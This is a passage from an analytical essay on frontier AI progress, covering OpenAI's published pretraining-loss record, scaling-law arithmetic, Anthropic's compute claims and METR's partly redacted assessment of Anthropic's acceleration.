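Distillation has other limits. A small student loses some of the teacher's abilities, especially its knowledge of facts, and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The leading companies can keep their best models private. A company that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task will probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

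A company can also learn very little from a model's answers about its learning rate, the mix of its training data or the faults its engineers had to fix. A company that distills a rival's model gains some of its abilities but still has to learn these things elsewhere before it can train a better one. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used about 5,000 answers from o1 to improve an Alibaba model, warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

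## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed and withheld

Studies that compare finished models, such as the one covering 809 models, have to rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute the leading companies use. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their own measurements, which outsiders can use to check a few of those guesses, though each company chose what to release.

### OpenAI's loss record

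In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. For example, a company might agree not to train a model below a certain loss until it could monitor its models well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for common standards was more urgent.

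The test text is OpenAI's own program code, as in the GPT-4 forecast. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 40 percent. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to about 45 percent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

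### Why ordinary scaling does not explain the break

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. If R is the reducible loss, and R is proportional to C^(−α), then

yearly fall in loss = α × g × R

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of compute. When a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, g stays constant while R shrinks, so the yearly fall shrinks too. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, g would have to rise more than sevenfold. A company that had been tripling its compute every year would have to start multiplying it by more than 3^7, or about 2,200.

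Better algorithms and data could have caused part of the drop in loss, since they act like extra compute. How much they had to contribute depends on the irreducible loss, which outsiders do not know for OpenAI's code. Nine months at the faster rate lowers the loss by about 0.12. The table shows how much more compute, or equivalent efficiency, would be needed to lower a model's loss from 0.90 to 0.78 if α were 0.15, the illustrative exponent used earlier.

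| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 4.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 450 times |

A company could plausibly get an elevenfold increase by moving from a modest run to a very large one. A 450-fold increase in nine months would have to come mostly from better methods or data, because a company could not scale up its runs that much in that time. The loss record is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

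A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

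The timing fits, as does Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The two rates average to a fall of about 0.047 a year over the four years from late 2022. That is only about twice the earlier rate, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from an unusually slow period before it.

If this explanation is right, the record illustrates how hard large runs can be. OpenAI had plenty of compute and could run any small experiment it wanted, yet it apparently took two years to get gains from larger pretraining runs. If new methods caused the break, the record shows that they were valuable but not what they were. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates. That version would help separate the two explanations, but rivals would also learn much more from it.

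### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. Each token would then be longer and harder to predict, and a model that predicts the code equally well would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would cancel out about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

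This error would exaggerate the break by making the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. It would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small, and it contains only code from one company. Because every model is tested on the same text, chance should affect comparisons between models less than it affects any single loss. A bigger worry is that a model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would do better on this test without improving as much on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the ordinary choices that companies keep refining. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

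The same break does not appear in broader measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts text better might therefore gain less than expected when it reasons at length. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

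### Similar losses and very different abilities

OpenAI's models show how loosely loss and ability are connected. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

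Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress comes from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

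So an outsider who could forecast a company's pretraining loss perfectly would still miss a large part of its progress. Even someone who also knew the later training methods might not know what the model could do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Rivals can use the record to see how fast OpenAI's losses are falling, but they cannot compare their own models' losses with OpenAI's because the test code is private.

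### Anthropic's account of its compute

Kaplan replied to Pachocki twelve days later with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called algorithms the main source of recent gains and said that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

If that is true, outside studies may credit scale with gains that came from methods the companies never described. Suppose a company using its old methods would have needed 100 times its previous model's compute to match its new model. Outsiders believe it used 30 times as much compute as before, but it used only three times as much.

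| | Outsiders' estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 30 times | 3 times |
| Gain from better methods and data | 3.3 times | 33 times |
| Share of the improvement due to compute | 74 percent | 24 percent |

The shares compare logarithms. The error matters because it grew between the two models. If outsiders had overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, their estimate of its growth would still have been correct.

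An error of constant size distorts comparisons between companies. If outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute by a factor of ten but know a competitor's exactly, they will underestimate Anthropic's efficiency relative to that competitor by the same factor. Both kinds of error could affect the regression on 809 models, which may be one reason its estimate of Anthropic's company effect is so uncertain.

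Correcting the compute figures would leave more of the improvement unexplained by compute, but it would not show that the rest came from secrets. Some of the gain could come from published methods, better training text or careful engineering, and some from scale-dependent improvements, which a small run would have shown only faintly.

Kaplan's figures also make the compute gap between Anthropic and its followers look smaller. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, one-seventeenth of 10^26. If a frontier Claude model used less than 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot's run was more than one-seventeenth as large as Claude's, and differences in method may matter more than people assumed.

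Kaplan did not give the compute of individual models, so outsiders can't recalculate the shares. His statement covers most of the 2026 models and does not specify how much compute the largest one used. METR did see internal figures. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This finding is narrower than Kaplan's claim because it concerns only the change in the rate of progress, not the main source of that progress.

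### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for the assessment, which it carried out between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

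METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence that METR could publish gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

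The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions because of Anthropic's redactions. Bot Mutiny lists the evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says it could report when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

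Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, defended the redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his view that publishing the redacted material could hurt Anthropic commercially and help competitors speed up their research.

Anthropic seems to believe that even a summary of its internal measurements would help competitors. This is reasonable, since OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped other companies even though it left out the algorithm. An estimate of how much Anthropic had gained from one kind of research could help them in a similar way.

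The redactions are much weaker evidence of how valuable the knowledge is. Anthropic could remove any non-public information it wanted to, and it faced few consequences for doing so beyond some criticism. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it other reasons to be careful. Anthropic may not know what its competitors have already discovered, and it did not need to find out before deciding what to remove. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled much.

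The redactions also don't show whether outsiders could learn the same things from small experiments. If no outsider had thought to try, a result could stay secret and valuable for a few months even though a university group could reproduce it in a week.

Labs can also quickly change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected, without inside information, that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld the losses on November 5 and published a version of them on December 4, after OpenAI had published its own.

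In September, Anthropic wrote that developers should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Seven weeks later, it withheld most of METR's best evidence. The two positions are hard to reconcile in practice because anything a company tells the public also reaches its competitors.

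### Did Anthropic find something new or catch up?

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may come from a method that OpenAI already had. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series of posts, responds to METR's assessment by comparing the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. In nostalgebraist's view, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced results at Anthropic about a year later than at OpenAI.

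That would be useful evidence of how fast such knowledge spreads. This explanation is compatible with the rumor that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, if the basic method was easy to copy but getting its full benefit at large scale took another year.

The evidence for this reading is weak, because each company has released few models and the scores are noisy. METR's staff, who had access to internal data that might support or contradict the reading, attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance by October 2026. They thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed.

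### How companies divide their compute

Kaplan thinks algorithms have driven recent progress but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because companies use a great deal of compute to find and test algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that most of this research spending went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. The balance was similar at MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

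Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives internal snapshots of three measures that the company wants developers to track, including compute allocation. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. But no outsider has yet verified how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

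Heavy use of compute for experiments could mean that small experiments are not enough. A company that could choose its methods reliably with runs a million times smaller than the final one would seem to have little reason to use more compute on experiments than on the final run.

The obvious reply is that companies may run a very large number of small experiments. Suppose that a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year for experiments, five times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run. It could spend all of that in any of these ways:

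| Size of each experiment | Compute of each, in FLOP | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | about 4.2 million |
| One percent of the frontier run | 10^24 | 500 |
| As large as the frontier run | 10^26 | 5 |

The split between experiments and final runs would be the same in all three cases, so the split alone cannot distinguish them. The first case would require more than 11,000 experiments a day. Human researchers could not design that many, though AI agents might. A real company almost certainly runs experiments of many sizes.

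When experiments vary this much in size, most of them can be small while most of the compute goes to a few large ones. Ten thousand of the 1-billion-parameter runs would use less than half as much compute as one of the two large runs in which Microsoft AI found its rank reversal. Microsoft AI's researchers used several thousand small models to choose the final data mix. They could truthfully say that small experiments guided most of their choices, even though a few lessons came from runs that hardly any outsider could afford.

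Companies use some of their experimental compute for reasons unrelated to whether small runs give the right answers. They test reinforcement learning on models that are already strong, and they train models they later decide not to release. They may also run large tests because they can afford to, or because a wrong choice in a frontier run would be so expensive that slightly more confidence is worth the cost.

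AI assistance is probably increasing the number of experiments. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If the extra experiments had needed much more compute than the company had, faster coding would not have helped much. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra research labor doubles the rate of progress, this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits experiments.

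METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks. Davidson counts this as evidence against compute becoming a limit, but still thinks it could become one later, especially if many of the best algorithms show their value only at larger scales. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see whether METR considered how large an experiment must be before Anthropic's researchers trust the result.
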